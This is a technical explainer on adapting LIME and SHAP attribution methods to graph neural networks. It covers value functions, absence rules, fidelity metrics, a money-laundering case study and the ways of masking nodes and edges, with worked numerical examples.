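# Applying LIME and SHAP to Models That Operate on Graphs

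## LIME, SHAP and graph neural networks in brief

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, 2016) and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations, 2017) are methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Each gives every part of the input an attribution, a score for how much that part contributed to the output. Both switch off parts of the input, rerun the model on what is left, and calculate the scores from the changes in the output, so neither needs access to the model's internals. They suit tables, texts and images best, because these split easily into a fixed list of columns, words or patches.

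A graph consists of nodes and the edges that link them, such as atoms and bonds in a molecule, papers and citations in a library, or people and friendships on a social network. A graph neural network (GNN) represents each node as a list of numbers, which it computes by repeatedly combining the node's representation with information from its neighbours. The GNN's prediction for one node therefore depends on other nodes and on the edges that connect them, which causes problems for LIME and SHAP when they are applied unchanged.

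### LIME

A model that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near a single input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which relies on this idea. LIME fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one near that input, and uses the surrogate's coefficients as the explanation.

LIME first rewrites the input $x$ as a list of on/off features $x'$, which need not be the features the model uses. For a text, each entry records whether a word is present, even if the classifier works on word embeddings. For an image, each entry represents a patch of similar pixels, which is painted grey when the entry is off. LIME then creates random variations of $x'$ by picking a number at random, keeping that many of the features that were on, and switching off the others. It converts each variation $z'$ back into an input $z$ in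 the original format and runs the model $f$ on it to get the output $f(z)$.

Variations close to the original matter more than distant ones, so each gets a weight

$$\pi_x(z)=\exp\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right),$$

where $D$ is a distance (cosine distance for text, ordinary Euclidean distance for images) and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off. The surrogate $g$ is the linear model that minimises

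$$\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g).$$

The sum measures how poorly $g$ approximates $f$ on the weighted samples. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity, and LIME sets it to infinity when more than $K$ coefficients are nonzero, which limits the explanation to $K$ words or patches. Solving this problem exactly is intractable, so LIME selects $K$ features with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by weighted least squares.

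One of the original examples shows that LIME can expose a flaw that a model's accuracy doesn't reveal. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" reached 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned an accident of the dataset.

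Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits of LIME. First, the on/off features may be unable to express the reason for a prediction. If a model classes sepia-toned photographs as "retro", for example, no list of present and absent patches can explain why. Second, a linear surrogate fails when the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, though users can measure the misfit on the samples and report it. They thought the method fairly robust to sampling noise because distant samples get little weight, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that fitting a LIME explanation introduces several sources of uncertainty. None of these weaknesses is specific to graphs, so when LIME does badly on a graph, the graph structure may not be the cause.

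### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

SHAP comes from cooperative game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how a group of players should divide their joint earnings when some contribute more than others and the contributions depend on who else takes part. In an explanation, the players are the parts of the input and the earnings are the model's output. A coalition $S$ is the set of players treated as present, with all others treated as absent. The value function $v(S)$ gives the model's output for a coalition minus its output when no players are present, so $v(\emptyset)=0$.

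With $d$ players in a set $N$, the Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is what $i$ adds by joining $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$ if the players arrive one by one in random order. A player's Shapley value is therefore their average contribution on arrival, over all orders.

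Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, state the four axioms that single out this formula:

- Efficiency: the values of all players add up to $v(N)$, so the attributions account for the whole output.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
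- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two games, each player's value is the sum of that player's values in the two. (The survey states this in a slightly more general form that also covers weighted sums.)

If absent features are set to 0, the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$ outputs 0 with either feature alone and 1 with both. The feature added first therefore contributes 0, and the one added second contributes 1. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a Shapley value of 1/2. If the model is instead $f=x_1x_2+2x_1$, the dummy axiom assigns feature 2 nothing for the new term, and efficiency assigns feature 1 the full 2. By additivity, the features' Shapley values are then 2.5 and 0.5, which sum to the model's output of 3.

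The product $x_1x_2$ also shows why the axioms allow only one attribution. It is an example of a game whose value is 1 when every member of some set $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom gives players outside $T$ zero, and symmetry and efficiency together give each member of $T$ a share of $1/|T|$. Every value function is a weighted sum of such games, so the weighted form of additivity determines its attribution too.

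The axioms do not define "absent". Suppose that in the product example an absent feature 1 takes the value 1 instead of 0, while an absent feature 2 still takes the value 0. Then feature 1 never changes anything, and the values become 0 and 1, although the model and prediction are the same. Sarpong and Commey list three common rules for absent features: replace them with fixed reference values, average over values from a reference dataset, or average over the values that are likely given the features still present. The last two agree only if the features are statistically independent. Choosing a rule is even harder on graphs.

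Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought this apparatus together with LIME. They defined SHAP values as the Shapley values one gets when $v(S)$ is the model's expected output given the features in $S$. Since that expectation is difficult to compute, the usual shortcut treats the absent features as independent of the present ones. Their central observation concerns explanations of the form

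$$g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i z'_i,$$

where $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if not. LIME's surrogate has this form, and so do the explanations of several other methods. Lundberg and Lee required that $g$ reproduce the model's output exactly at the input itself, that missing features get zero, and that a feature's score never fall when the model changes so as to rely on it at least as much in every coalition. Once the rule for absence is settled, only one choice of coefficients passes, and it is the Shapley values.

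LIME's coefficients generally differ from these, because its weights and its penalty are rules of thumb. KernelSHAP is the same regression with the penalty removed and with the weight

$$\pi(z')=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(d-|z'|)},$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of features present. With four features, a coalition of one gets weight 1/4, a coalition of two gets 1/8, and a coalition of three gets 1/4 again. LIME's weights shrink as more of the input disappears, whereas here a nearly empty input counts as much as a nearly full one. For the empty and the full coalition the formula divides by zero. KernelSHAP turns these two infinite weights into hard constraints: $\phi_0$ must equal the output with everything absent, and all coefficients together must add up to $f(x)$.

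In the product example, the constraints are $\phi_0=0$ and $\phi_1+\phi_2=1$. The two remaining coalitions have one feature each, and both have output 0 and weight 1/2, so the regression minimises $\tfrac12\phi_1^2+\tfrac12\phi_2^2$. The minimum is at $\phi_1=\phi_2=\tfrac12$, which matches the Shapley values from before. A plain least-squares fit that weights all four coalitions equally also has slopes of 1/2, but its intercept is −1/4, so it outputs 3/4 at the input being explained, where the model outputs 1.

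Computing Shapley values exactly requires the model's output on all $2^d$ coalitions of $d$ features, which is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Many ordinary graphs have more nodes than that. In practice, KernelSHAP samples a small share of the coalitions, which introduces some error.

### Graphs and message passing

A computer usually stores a graph as two tables. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per node, and the adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. In Cora, a standard benchmark, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers and the edges are 5,429 citation links. Each paper has 1,433 features that record which words it contains, and the task is to classify the papers into seven subjects.

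A GNN works in rounds of message passing, one per layer. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, gave the scheme its name when they recast a number of earlier models in one framework. In the notation of Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, layer $k$ computes for each node $v$

$$h_v^{(k)}=\text{COMBINE}\Big(h_v^{(k-1)},\ \text{AGGREGATE}\big(\{h_u^{(k-1)}:u\in\mathcal N(v)\}\big)\Big).$$

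Here $h_v^{(k)}$ is the representation of node $v$ after $k$ rounds, $\mathcal N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $h_v^{(0)}$ is its feature vector. AGGREGATE pools the neighbours' representations, and COMBINE merges the result with the node's previous representation. Training adjusts the parameters of both functions.

A chain of three nodes, A–B–C, shows how information travels through a graph. The nodes start with the single features 1, 2 and 4, and each round replaces a node's number with the sum of its own and its neighbours' numbers. After one round, A holds 3, B holds 7 and C holds 6. After the second, A holds 3 + 7 = 10. If C's feature had been 0, A would still hold 3 after one round but only 6 after two. C has no edge to A, so it affects A's result only through B.

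A node's receptive field is the set of nodes that can affect its output. For a GNN with $L$ layers, these are the nodes within $L$ links. A two-layer network on Cora thus classifies a paper from its own words and those of papers one or two citations away. An explainer can attribute the prediction only to inputs within this region.

The network uses the final node representations differently depending on the task. In node classification, it predicts a label for each node, such as a paper's subject, from that node's representation. In graph classification, it predicts one label for a whole graph, such as whether a molecule causes mutations. This requires a readout, a final step that turns all the node representations into one prediction, often by summing them first. In link prediction, the network estimates whether an edge should join two nodes.

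Three architectures turn up again and again in experiments with explainers, and they differ mainly in how much each neighbour counts. The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, has the layer

$$H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\big(\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\big).$$

$H^{(l)}$ stacks the representations of all nodes, $W^{(l)}$ holds the trainable weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. $\tilde A$ is the adjacency matrix with an extra edge from every node to itself, and $\tilde D$ holds the nodes' degrees, counting the extra edge. Neighbour $u$ enters the update of $v$ with weight $1/\sqrt{\deg(u)\deg(v)}$. If both have degree 4, the weight is 1/4; if $v$ has degree 4 but $u$ is a much-cited paper of degree 25, it falls to 1/10. These weights depend only on the graph, so deleting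 one edge also changes the weights on other edges.

Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, let the network learn the weights instead. Their model, GAT, computes a score $e_{vu}$ for each neighbour from the current representations of both nodes and converts the scores into shares that sum to one:

$$\alpha_{vu}=\frac{\exp(e_{vu})}{\sum_{w\in\mathcal N(v)}\exp(e_{vw})},$$

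where the neighbourhood includes $v$ itself. The update is then a weighted sum with these shares. It is tempting to read the attention weights as a ready-made explanation, and Veličković and colleagues suggested that analysing them might help interpretability. But a given edge has one set of attention weights per layer, whichever node's prediction is in question, while its importance can differ completely from one prediction to the next.

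The graph isomorphism network (GIN), which Xu and colleagues designed, simply adds the neighbours up:

$$h_v^{(k)}=\text{MLP}^{(k)}\Big((1+\epsilon^{(k)})\,h_v^{(k-1)}+\sum_{u\in\mathcal N(v)}h_u^{(k-1)}\Big).$$

MLP is a small ordinary neural network, and $\epsilon$ is a number, fixed or learned, that sets how much the node's own representation counts. GIN sums over neighbours because averaging can hide differences between neighbourhoods. Neighbours with values 2 and 4 have the same mean, 3, as neighbours with values 2, 2, 4 and 4, but their sums are 6 and 12. The Weisfeiler–Lehman test is a classical procedure that compares graphs by relabelling nodes according to their neighbours' labels. Xu and colleagues proved that GIN can distinguish any two graphs that this test can. No GNN that works by aggregating neighbours can do better than the test. GIN remains in use. *Alleviating Limited Effectiveness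 and Multi-Class Collapse in Deep Graph-level Clustering* (2026) adopts both its summed update and a summed readout.

### Two explainers made for graphs

Most experiments with LIME-like and SHAP-like methods on graphs compare them with two explainers of other kinds. One is *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019), which explains one prediction at a time. It uses gradient descent to learn a mask of numbers between 0 and 1 over the edges in the receptive field, and a second mask over the node features, so that the masked graph still leads to the original prediction. A penalty keeps the masks small, and a threshold then removes the weak edges, leaving a subgraph as the explanation.

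*Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduces PGExplainer, which trains one neural network on many predictions to estimate how important each edge is. The network uses the GNN's representations of the two nodes that the edge connects. It can then explain new instances without further training, but it scores only edges, not node features.

### Faithfulness, fidelity and sparsity

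An explanation can be convincing but wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computes. The explanation in the newsgroup example above is implausible as an account of how to recognise atheism, but it is valuable because it may be a faithful account of a bad classifier. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is dangerous. For example, a judge who sees one alongside a forecast of reoffending will trust reasoning the model did not use.

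Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. They also object to human-provided answer keys, since these record what a model ought to use. This objection applies to a popular test in graph research, in which researchers plant a small pattern in an artificial graph, let it determine the labels, and check whether the explainer finds it, because a GNN may have learned to predict the labels from something else. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because any explanation simpler than the model must lose something, and a critic can always find a counterexample.

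The alternative is to test the explanation on the model itself, by erasing what it marks as important and watching the output. For graphs the standard scores are Fid+ and Fid−, short for fidelity. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, define them as follows for $n$ explained graphs:

$$\text{Fid}^{+}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(f(G_i)_{y_i}-f(G_i^{1-m_i})_{y_i}\Big)$$

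$$\text{Fid}^{-}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(f(G_i)_{y_i}-f(G_i^{m_i})_{y_i}\Big)$$

$f(G_i)_{y_i}$ is the probability that the model gives to its original prediction $y_i$, and $m_i$ marks the nodes, edges or features in the explanation. The graph $G_i^{m_i}$ keeps only those parts, and $G_i^{1-m_i}$ removes them. A high Fid+ means that the probability drops sharply when the explanation is removed. A low Fid− means that the explanation alone is nearly enough to produce the prediction. A coarser version of both scores records only whether the predicted class changes.

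Either score is easy to improve by making the explanation larger, and so papers report sparsity alongside them:

$$\text{Sparsity}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(1-\frac{|m_i|}{|M_i|}\Big),$$

where $|m_i|$ counts the parts in the explanation and $|M_i|$ all the parts in the graph. Suppose a model gives a molecule of 20 atoms a probability of 0.90 of being toxic, and an explainer picks out 5 atoms. Without them the probability drops to 0.30, and with nothing but them it is 0.85. Then Fid+ is 0.60, Fid− is 0.05 and sparsity is 0.75, which would be a very good result. Negative values also occur. A negative Fid+ means that the model became more confident after losing the supposedly important parts, and a negative Fid− that it is more confident on the explanation alone than on the full graph.

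Most explainers output continuous scores, so researchers must choose a cut-off above which a part of the graph counts as important. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) notes that papers often don't state this cut-off. Yuan and colleagues recommend comparing methods only at equal sparsity. Even then, a score is hard to interpret without a baseline from the same dataset. When they scored edges at random at a sparsity of 0.7, Fid+ was 0.09 on a dataset of sentences represented as graphs and 0.49 on an artificial dataset with planted patterns. A Fid+ of 0.4 would therefore be far better than random on the first dataset but worse than random on the second.

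Some papers combine Fid+ and Fid− into one score. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) reports Fid+ minus Fid−, averaged over several levels of sparsity; for the molecule above, the difference at its one level would be 0.55. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) reverses the labels, using Fid+ for the graph that keeps only the explanation and Fid− for the graph that has lost it, so readers have to check each paper's definition before comparing figures. The scores can mislead even when papers compute them the same way. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) notes that a cut-down graph may be an out-of-distribution input, unlike anything the model met in training.

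## Which assumptions of LIME and SHAP fail on graphs

LIME and SHAP assume that an input splits into a fixed list of features, that each feature can change while the others stay the same, that two inputs have a meaningful distance between them, and that each instance is separate from the others in the dataset. A table of loan applicants has fixed columns and self-contained rows, although its columns are usually correlated. A graph meets none of these conditions without extra work.

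### The simplest misuse

Suppose a one-layer model predicts a number for a node by averaging one feature over the node and its three neighbours. The node's own value is 6, the neighbours' values are 10, 6 and 2, and the dataset average is 2. The model outputs 24/4 = 6.

A user who treats the node as a row in a table perturbs only its own value. LIME then fits a slope of 1/4, although raising the feature by 1 on all four nodes would raise the output by 1. With 24 neighbours instead of three, the slope would be 1/25. For SHAP, Lundberg and Lee give a shortcut for linear models with independent features, $\phi_i=w_i(x_i-E[x_i])$, which here yields ¼ × (6 − 2) = 1. If the values of all four nodes are players, the same formula gives 1, 2, 1 and 0. The neighbour with value 10 contributes twice as much as the node itself, but tabular SHAP includes that contribution in the base value $\phi_0$, which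 is 5 instead of 2. Efficiency still holds, since 5 + 1 = 6, so checking it doesn't reveal the problem.

The attributions leave out the links altogether. Deleting the link to the neighbour with value 2 raises the model's output, the average, from 6 to 7.33. But that neighbour's value had an attribution of 0 because it equals the dataset average.

It is easy to mistakenly treat a GNN as a function of a single node's features, because the standard LIME and SHAP packages for tables pass the model one feature vector at a time. *GraphLIME* (Huang, Yamada and colleagues, 2020) writes the GNN this way, even though the paper warns that LIME can do poorly on GNNs because it ignores the graph structure.

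### Which parts count as players

The list of features may differ from one input to the next, as it does for texts of different lengths, but the parts of a graph overlap. Removing a node also removes its links, so a coalition that includes a link but leaves out one of its nodes has no obvious meaning. Sarpong and Commey note that the value function for a GNN must account for both the adjacency structure and the node features.

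The choice of players decides what the attributions mean. In the example above, the model and the prediction stay the same, but the Shapley values change completely:

| Players | Output with no players present | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| The node's own value | 5 | 1 |
| The values of the node and its neighbours | 2 | 1, 2, 1, 0 |
| The feature on all four nodes at once | 2 | 4 |
| The links to the neighbours with 10, 6 and 2 | 6 | 1.67, 0, −1.67 |

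The values in each row add up to the model's output of 6. The link values sum to zero because the model also outputs 6 for the node on its own. Whole subgraphs can also be players.

The same choice arises with a database of linked tables. In an example from *RelGNN* (2025), each row of a transactions table holds a price and two foreign keys, which identify a customer and a product in other tables. A GNN can treat every row as a node and every foreign key as a link. The players could then be columns, rows or links. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) scores columns such as the price. It excludes the keys because masking a key alters the structure of the data, so no link can receive credit.

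Research on database queries usually treats rows as players. *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* (2019) defines a row's Shapley value for a query, and *The Shapley Value in Database Management* (2024) surveys later work. Both divide the rows into endogenous ones, which are players, and exogenous ones, which are always present. For a yes/no query $q$, a set $E$ of endogenous rows has value $q(E\cup D_x)-q(D_x)$, where $D_x$ contains the exogenous rows. Suppose $q$ checks whether a customer has any transaction over $1,000, and two transactions qualify. If both are players, each gets a Shapley value of 1/2. If one is exogenous, the answer is yes even without the other, so the other gets 0. Anyone who holds part of the neighbourhood fixed when explaining a graph model makes the same choice.

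### Three meanings of "absent"

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, call the three common rules for absent features baseline, marginal and conditional. For an input $x$ with present features $S$ and absent features $\bar S$, the value functions are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{baseline:}\quad & v(S)=f(x_S,\,b_{\bar S})\\
\text{marginal:}\quad & v(S)=\mathbb E\big[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\big]\\
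\text{conditional:}\quad & v(S)=\mathbb E\big[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\big]
\end{aligned}$$

where $b$ is a fixed reference input and $X$ a random one from the data. (Subtracting the output for the empty coalition makes $v(\emptyset)=0$, as before.)

The baseline rule takes little computation, but the reference input can be arbitrary. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with zeros as the baseline. The attribution to a man's gender is 0 if the data code men as 0, and −10 if they code men as 1, although the two models are equivalent. SHAP's definition uses the conditional rule, but its usual shortcut is the marginal rule, which also averages over values that don't fit the features present. For linear models, Lundberg and Lee simplify the marginal rule further, to the baseline rule with averages as the reference input.

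*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) uses the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$ to show how the marginal and conditional rules differ. The marginal rule gives feature 2 no credit because the model never uses it, but the conditional rule gives it credit if it is correlated with feature 1.

On a graph, $x_1$ and $x_2$ could be the same on/off feature on two linked nodes. Suppose each is on half the time, the two agree with probability $h$, and both are on in the case to explain. The marginal attributions are 1/2 and 0. The conditional ones are

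$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac32-h\right),\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\left(h-\tfrac12\right),$$

so if the nodes agree 90% of the time, the node that the model ignores gets 0.2 and the one it uses gets 0.3. Chen, Covert and colleagues report a real case of this kind. A model that predicted mortality didn't use body mass index, but conditional Shapley values still ranked it as important because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure.

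Linked nodes often resemble each other. Papers mostly cite papers on the same subject, and friends tend to have similar interests. Strong correlations may affect only some columns of a table, but on such a graph they can recur for every feature along every link. In a table, the marginal rule can also copy all absent values from one other row, which keeps them consistent with each other. It can't do this on a graph, because another node's neighbourhood has a different size and no fixed order. The obvious substitute is to draw a value for each node separately, but this can produce unrealistic neighbourhoods. If a node has ten neighbours, and each agrees with it 90% of the time on a feature that is on half the time, at least four neighbours disagree with the node in about 1% of real neighbourhoods but in 83% of those produced by separate draws.

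The conditional rule avoids these strange neighbourhoods but requires an estimate of the conditional distribution. This is difficult even on tables, because almost no rows match an exact value such as a height of 5.879 feet. Chen, Covert and colleagues favour training an extra model to fill in absent values or to predict the output from partial inputs. A node-classification dataset may consist of only one graph, which offers few comparable neighbourhoods to learn from. The conditional rule can also credit nodes outside the receptive field because they resemble nodes inside it, even though they cannot affect the output.

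Most users get the marginal rule because the common packages implement it, as *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes. *shapr* (2025), which presents a package for conditional Shapley values, warns that marginal values can mislead when features are highly dependent. Dependence matters for linear models too. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) derives the formula $w_i(x_i-E[x_i])$ from the conditional rule only for independent features. If the neighbours in the averaging example resembled each other, the attributions 1, 2, 1 and 0 would generally change under the conditional rule.

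### Distance and separateness

If LIME measures distance on a list of on/off links, every deletion counts the same. Suppose LIME is explaining a two-layer GNN's prediction for node A, whose neighbour B has 20 further neighbours with no other route to A. Deleting the link A–B removes 21 nodes from A's receptive field, whereas deleting one of B's other links removes only one. LIME would treat both perturbed graphs as equally close to the original.

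Graphs have a natural distance, the number of links on the shortest path between two nodes, but it doesn't measure how different two inputs are. Huang and colleagues use this distance to redefine "local" in GraphLIME, which fits its surrogate to the real nodes around the target instead of perturbed copies of the target. The features of those nodes may be very different from the target's.

The assumption of separate instances fails because a node's features are also inputs to its neighbours' predictions. SHAP normally starts every explanation of a model from the same base value, the average prediction. But in the averaging example, tabular SHAP started from a base value of 5, which would have been different for a node with other neighbours. Two nodes with the same attribution of 1 may therefore have very different predictions, and the attributions don't explain the difference.

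### Objections that already applied to tables

Some failures of LIME and SHAP on graphs also occur on other kinds of data. LIME and KernelSHAP both query the model on out-of-distribution inputs, which Sarpong and Commey list among the general failure modes of attribution methods. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from a film review, where computing the Shapley value of "not" requires the model's output on the fragment "It not heartwarming". In a graph, removing nodes or links also changes how the remaining nodes exchange messages.

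LIME's results also depend on the width of its weighting kernel. Pousette and Rosendal (2024), in *Explainable Anti-Money Laundering*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, note that the standard package sets the width to $0.75\sqrt d$ for $d$ features, and they found no justification for this value. A kernel that is too wide makes the surrogate fit the model's global behaviour, and one that is too narrow leaves a nearly constant fit. If distance is measured over on/off features, the default width is hardly local, because a sample that has lost every feature still gets a weight of $\exp(-d/(2\cdot0.5625\,d))\approx0.41$.

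Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) raised a more fundamental objection to SHAP in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They studied methods that, like SHAP, are complete and linear. Completeness is the efficiency axiom, with the average output over reference data as the starting point. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. They asked whether a user can learn from SHAP's attributions how the model reacts when a feature changes a little, for example whether a higher credit score would improve an applicant's chance of a loan.

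The argument is easiest to follow with one feature. Completeness then forces the attribution to be $f(x)-\mathbb E[f(X)]$. One can make $f$ rise, fall or stay flat near $x$, and then bend it further away until the average produces any attribution one likes. The attribution therefore cannot reveal which way $f$ goes near $x$. The theorem extends this to many features and to any class of models that contains enough piecewise linear functions, as reasonably large neural networks do. Let sensitivity be the probability that a test detects some behaviour when the model has it, and specificity the probability that it rules the behaviour out when the model lacks it, each for the worst model in the class. For any test that uses only a complete and linear attribution,

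$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity},$$

which a coin flip also achieves.

Trained networks may behave better than a worst-case theorem suggests, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested how well attributions show in which direction to change a feature and whether the model is sensitive to it. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME, which is not complete, and plain gradients did much better than chance on some tabular tasks, but no method did on images. They recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then querying the model directly. With ten features and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect sensitivity to a 5% change more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

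The result applies to numerical node features if the GNN is flexible enough. It doesn't directly cover links, because the proof assumes continuous inputs and a link is either present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the result to extend to discrete inputs only if they have more than a few possible values.

Defenders of Shapley values reply that the values have a precise meaning once the value function $v$ is fixed. Chen, Covert and colleagues point out that each variant satisfies the axioms for its own game, and that people get confused when they read the axioms as claims about the model. The dummy axiom guarantees zero to a player that never changes $v$, which isn't the same as a feature the model never uses. Marginal values describe the function the model computes, while conditional values describe which features carry information about its output.

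*The Explanation Game* (2025) traces SHAP's theoretical flaws solely to the value function and keeps Shapley's formula. It proposes a value function that depends only on whether fixing the features in a coalition is sufficient for the prediction. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) requires that a feature get a score of zero if and only if it is irrelevant to the prediction.

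The defence is sound, but it doesn't answer Bilodeau and colleagues' objection that users often want to know something else, such as what happens if a feature changes slightly. On graphs, the defence also depends more on the value function, which has to define what a missing node or link means as well as what a missing number means.

### A test on money laundering

Pousette and Rosendal tried three explainers on a GNN: LIME, SHAP and GraphSVX, which computes Shapley values for both a node's features and its neighbours. They simulated payment networks of 100,000 accounts and about 1.7 million transactions, in which 25%, 5% or 1% of the accounts laundered money. Two accounts were linked if money had passed between them. Each account had 31 features, mostly totals, averages and counts of its transactions. The GNN, a GAT with one message-passing layer, classified the accounts.

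They avoided the simplest misuse of LIME and SHAP by changing a feature on all of the account's neighbours as well as on the account itself, so that every account would have the same output once all features were at their averages. In the averaging example, SHAP would then give the feature its full 4 instead of 1, but it would not show how much each node contributed.

Overwriting the neighbours' features backfired for LIME. LIME draws new values for all features, so every account in the neighbourhood ended up with identical features. An attention-weighted average of identical vectors is the same vector, whatever the weights, so the graph had no effect on the GNN's output. Pousette and Rosendal concluded that they should not have overwritten the neighbours for LIME.

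The three explainers agreed only partly. Any two shared about 40–60% of their five to ten most important features, while random rankings of 31 features would share 16% of the top five and 32% of the top ten. Two explainers put the same feature at the same rank 10–20% of the time, compared with about 3% by chance. Some disagreement was inevitable, because LIME and SHAP scored features across the neighbourhood while GraphSVX scored them on the account alone.

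Pousette and Rosendal reran the simulation without money laundering to find out which explainer was right, treating the features that changed most as the correct answer. SHAP matched one version of this answer key best, but agreement with the other version looked close to random, and they called the result inconclusive. The key also has the weakness that Jacovi and Goldberg identified, because it shows how laundering changed the data, not what the GNN relied on.

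Other measures favoured GraphSVX, with reservations. Its surrogate usually fitted the GNN better than LIME's did, though some of its fits were terrible on the easiest dataset. On the dataset with 5% launderers, about 60% of the neighbours with positive GraphSVX scores were launderers themselves, rising to 85% of those with scores above 0.9. Launderers trade with one another in the simulation, so this rise is more informative than either percentage alone. It shows that the scores are useful to investigators, but it doesn't show that they are faithful to the GNN.

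In a deletion test using LIME or SHAP rankings, about 15 of the 31 features had little effect on the output. Pousette and Rosendal caution that this may only reflect redundancy, since features such as the sum and median of an account's transactions are highly correlated. Some features also depend on those of linked accounts. A payment counts towards both the sender's outgoing total and the recipient's incoming total, so changing only one total produces data that no set of payments could match.

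### Where tabular SHAP is still reasonable

Tabular SHAP on a node's own features is a reasonable choice when the question concerns only those features and the graph stays fixed. For example, a bank may want to know how a customer's own record contributed to an alert, with the customer's contacts held fixed. For this kind of question, 1 is the right answer in the averaging example, provided we also report that the base value of 5 already includes the neighbours' contribution.

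It also suits models that don't pass messages. If a random forest uses columns such as the number of accounts that pay into an account, its input is an ordinary table, with the usual problem of correlated columns. Masking a column across the whole neighbourhood, as Pousette and Rosendal did for SHAP, is also defensible if the aim is only to rank kinds of features.

A quick check is to replace the neighbours' features with averages and, separately, to delete the links. If the output hardly changes in either test, leaving the neighbours out of the explanation probably loses little. If it changes a lot, or if the user wants to know which neighbour or link mattered, the explainer needs to include neighbours and links as players.

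## What it means to remove a node, an edge or a feature

Once nodes and edges are players, the value function has to specify the model's input when some of them are absent. For tabular data, LIME and SHAP replace an absent feature with another value, because the model expects every column. A GNN accepts graphs of any size, so researchers can delete nodes or edges outright. They can also leave the graph intact and change only its features or the messages passed along its edges. These operations generally produce different outputs, and therefore different attributions for the same model.

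### Seven masking operations

In the chain A–B–C from the first section, each node adds its neighbours' numbers to its own, so one round turns the features 1, 2 and 4 into 3, 7 and 6. A readout that adds these up predicts 16 for the whole graph. The table shows seven ways to remove C or the information it sends.

| Operation | What stays in place | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Set C's feature to 0 | Both edges, and C as a node that receives messages | 8 |
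| Set C's feature to the graph's mean, 7/3 | The same, plus an average signal from C | 12.67 |
| Isolate C by cutting all its edges | C and its feature, which the readout still counts | 10 |
| Delete the edge B–C | All nodes and features, and the edge A–B | 10 |
| Block the message from C to B | Both edges, all features, and the message from B to C | 12 |
| Keep only the subgraph induced by A and B | A, B and the edge between them | 6 |
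| Replace the message from C to B with noise of the same size | Both edges, all features, and the strength of the message | 16 or 8, at random |

An induced subgraph consists of a set of nodes and all the edges among them. If node C's contribution is the drop in the model's output when C is removed, its value depends on how C is removed. The contribution is 8 if C's feature is set to zero, 3.33 if the feature is replaced by the mean, 6 if C stays in the graph but loses its edges, and 10 if C is deleted, leaving the subgraph induced by the other nodes.

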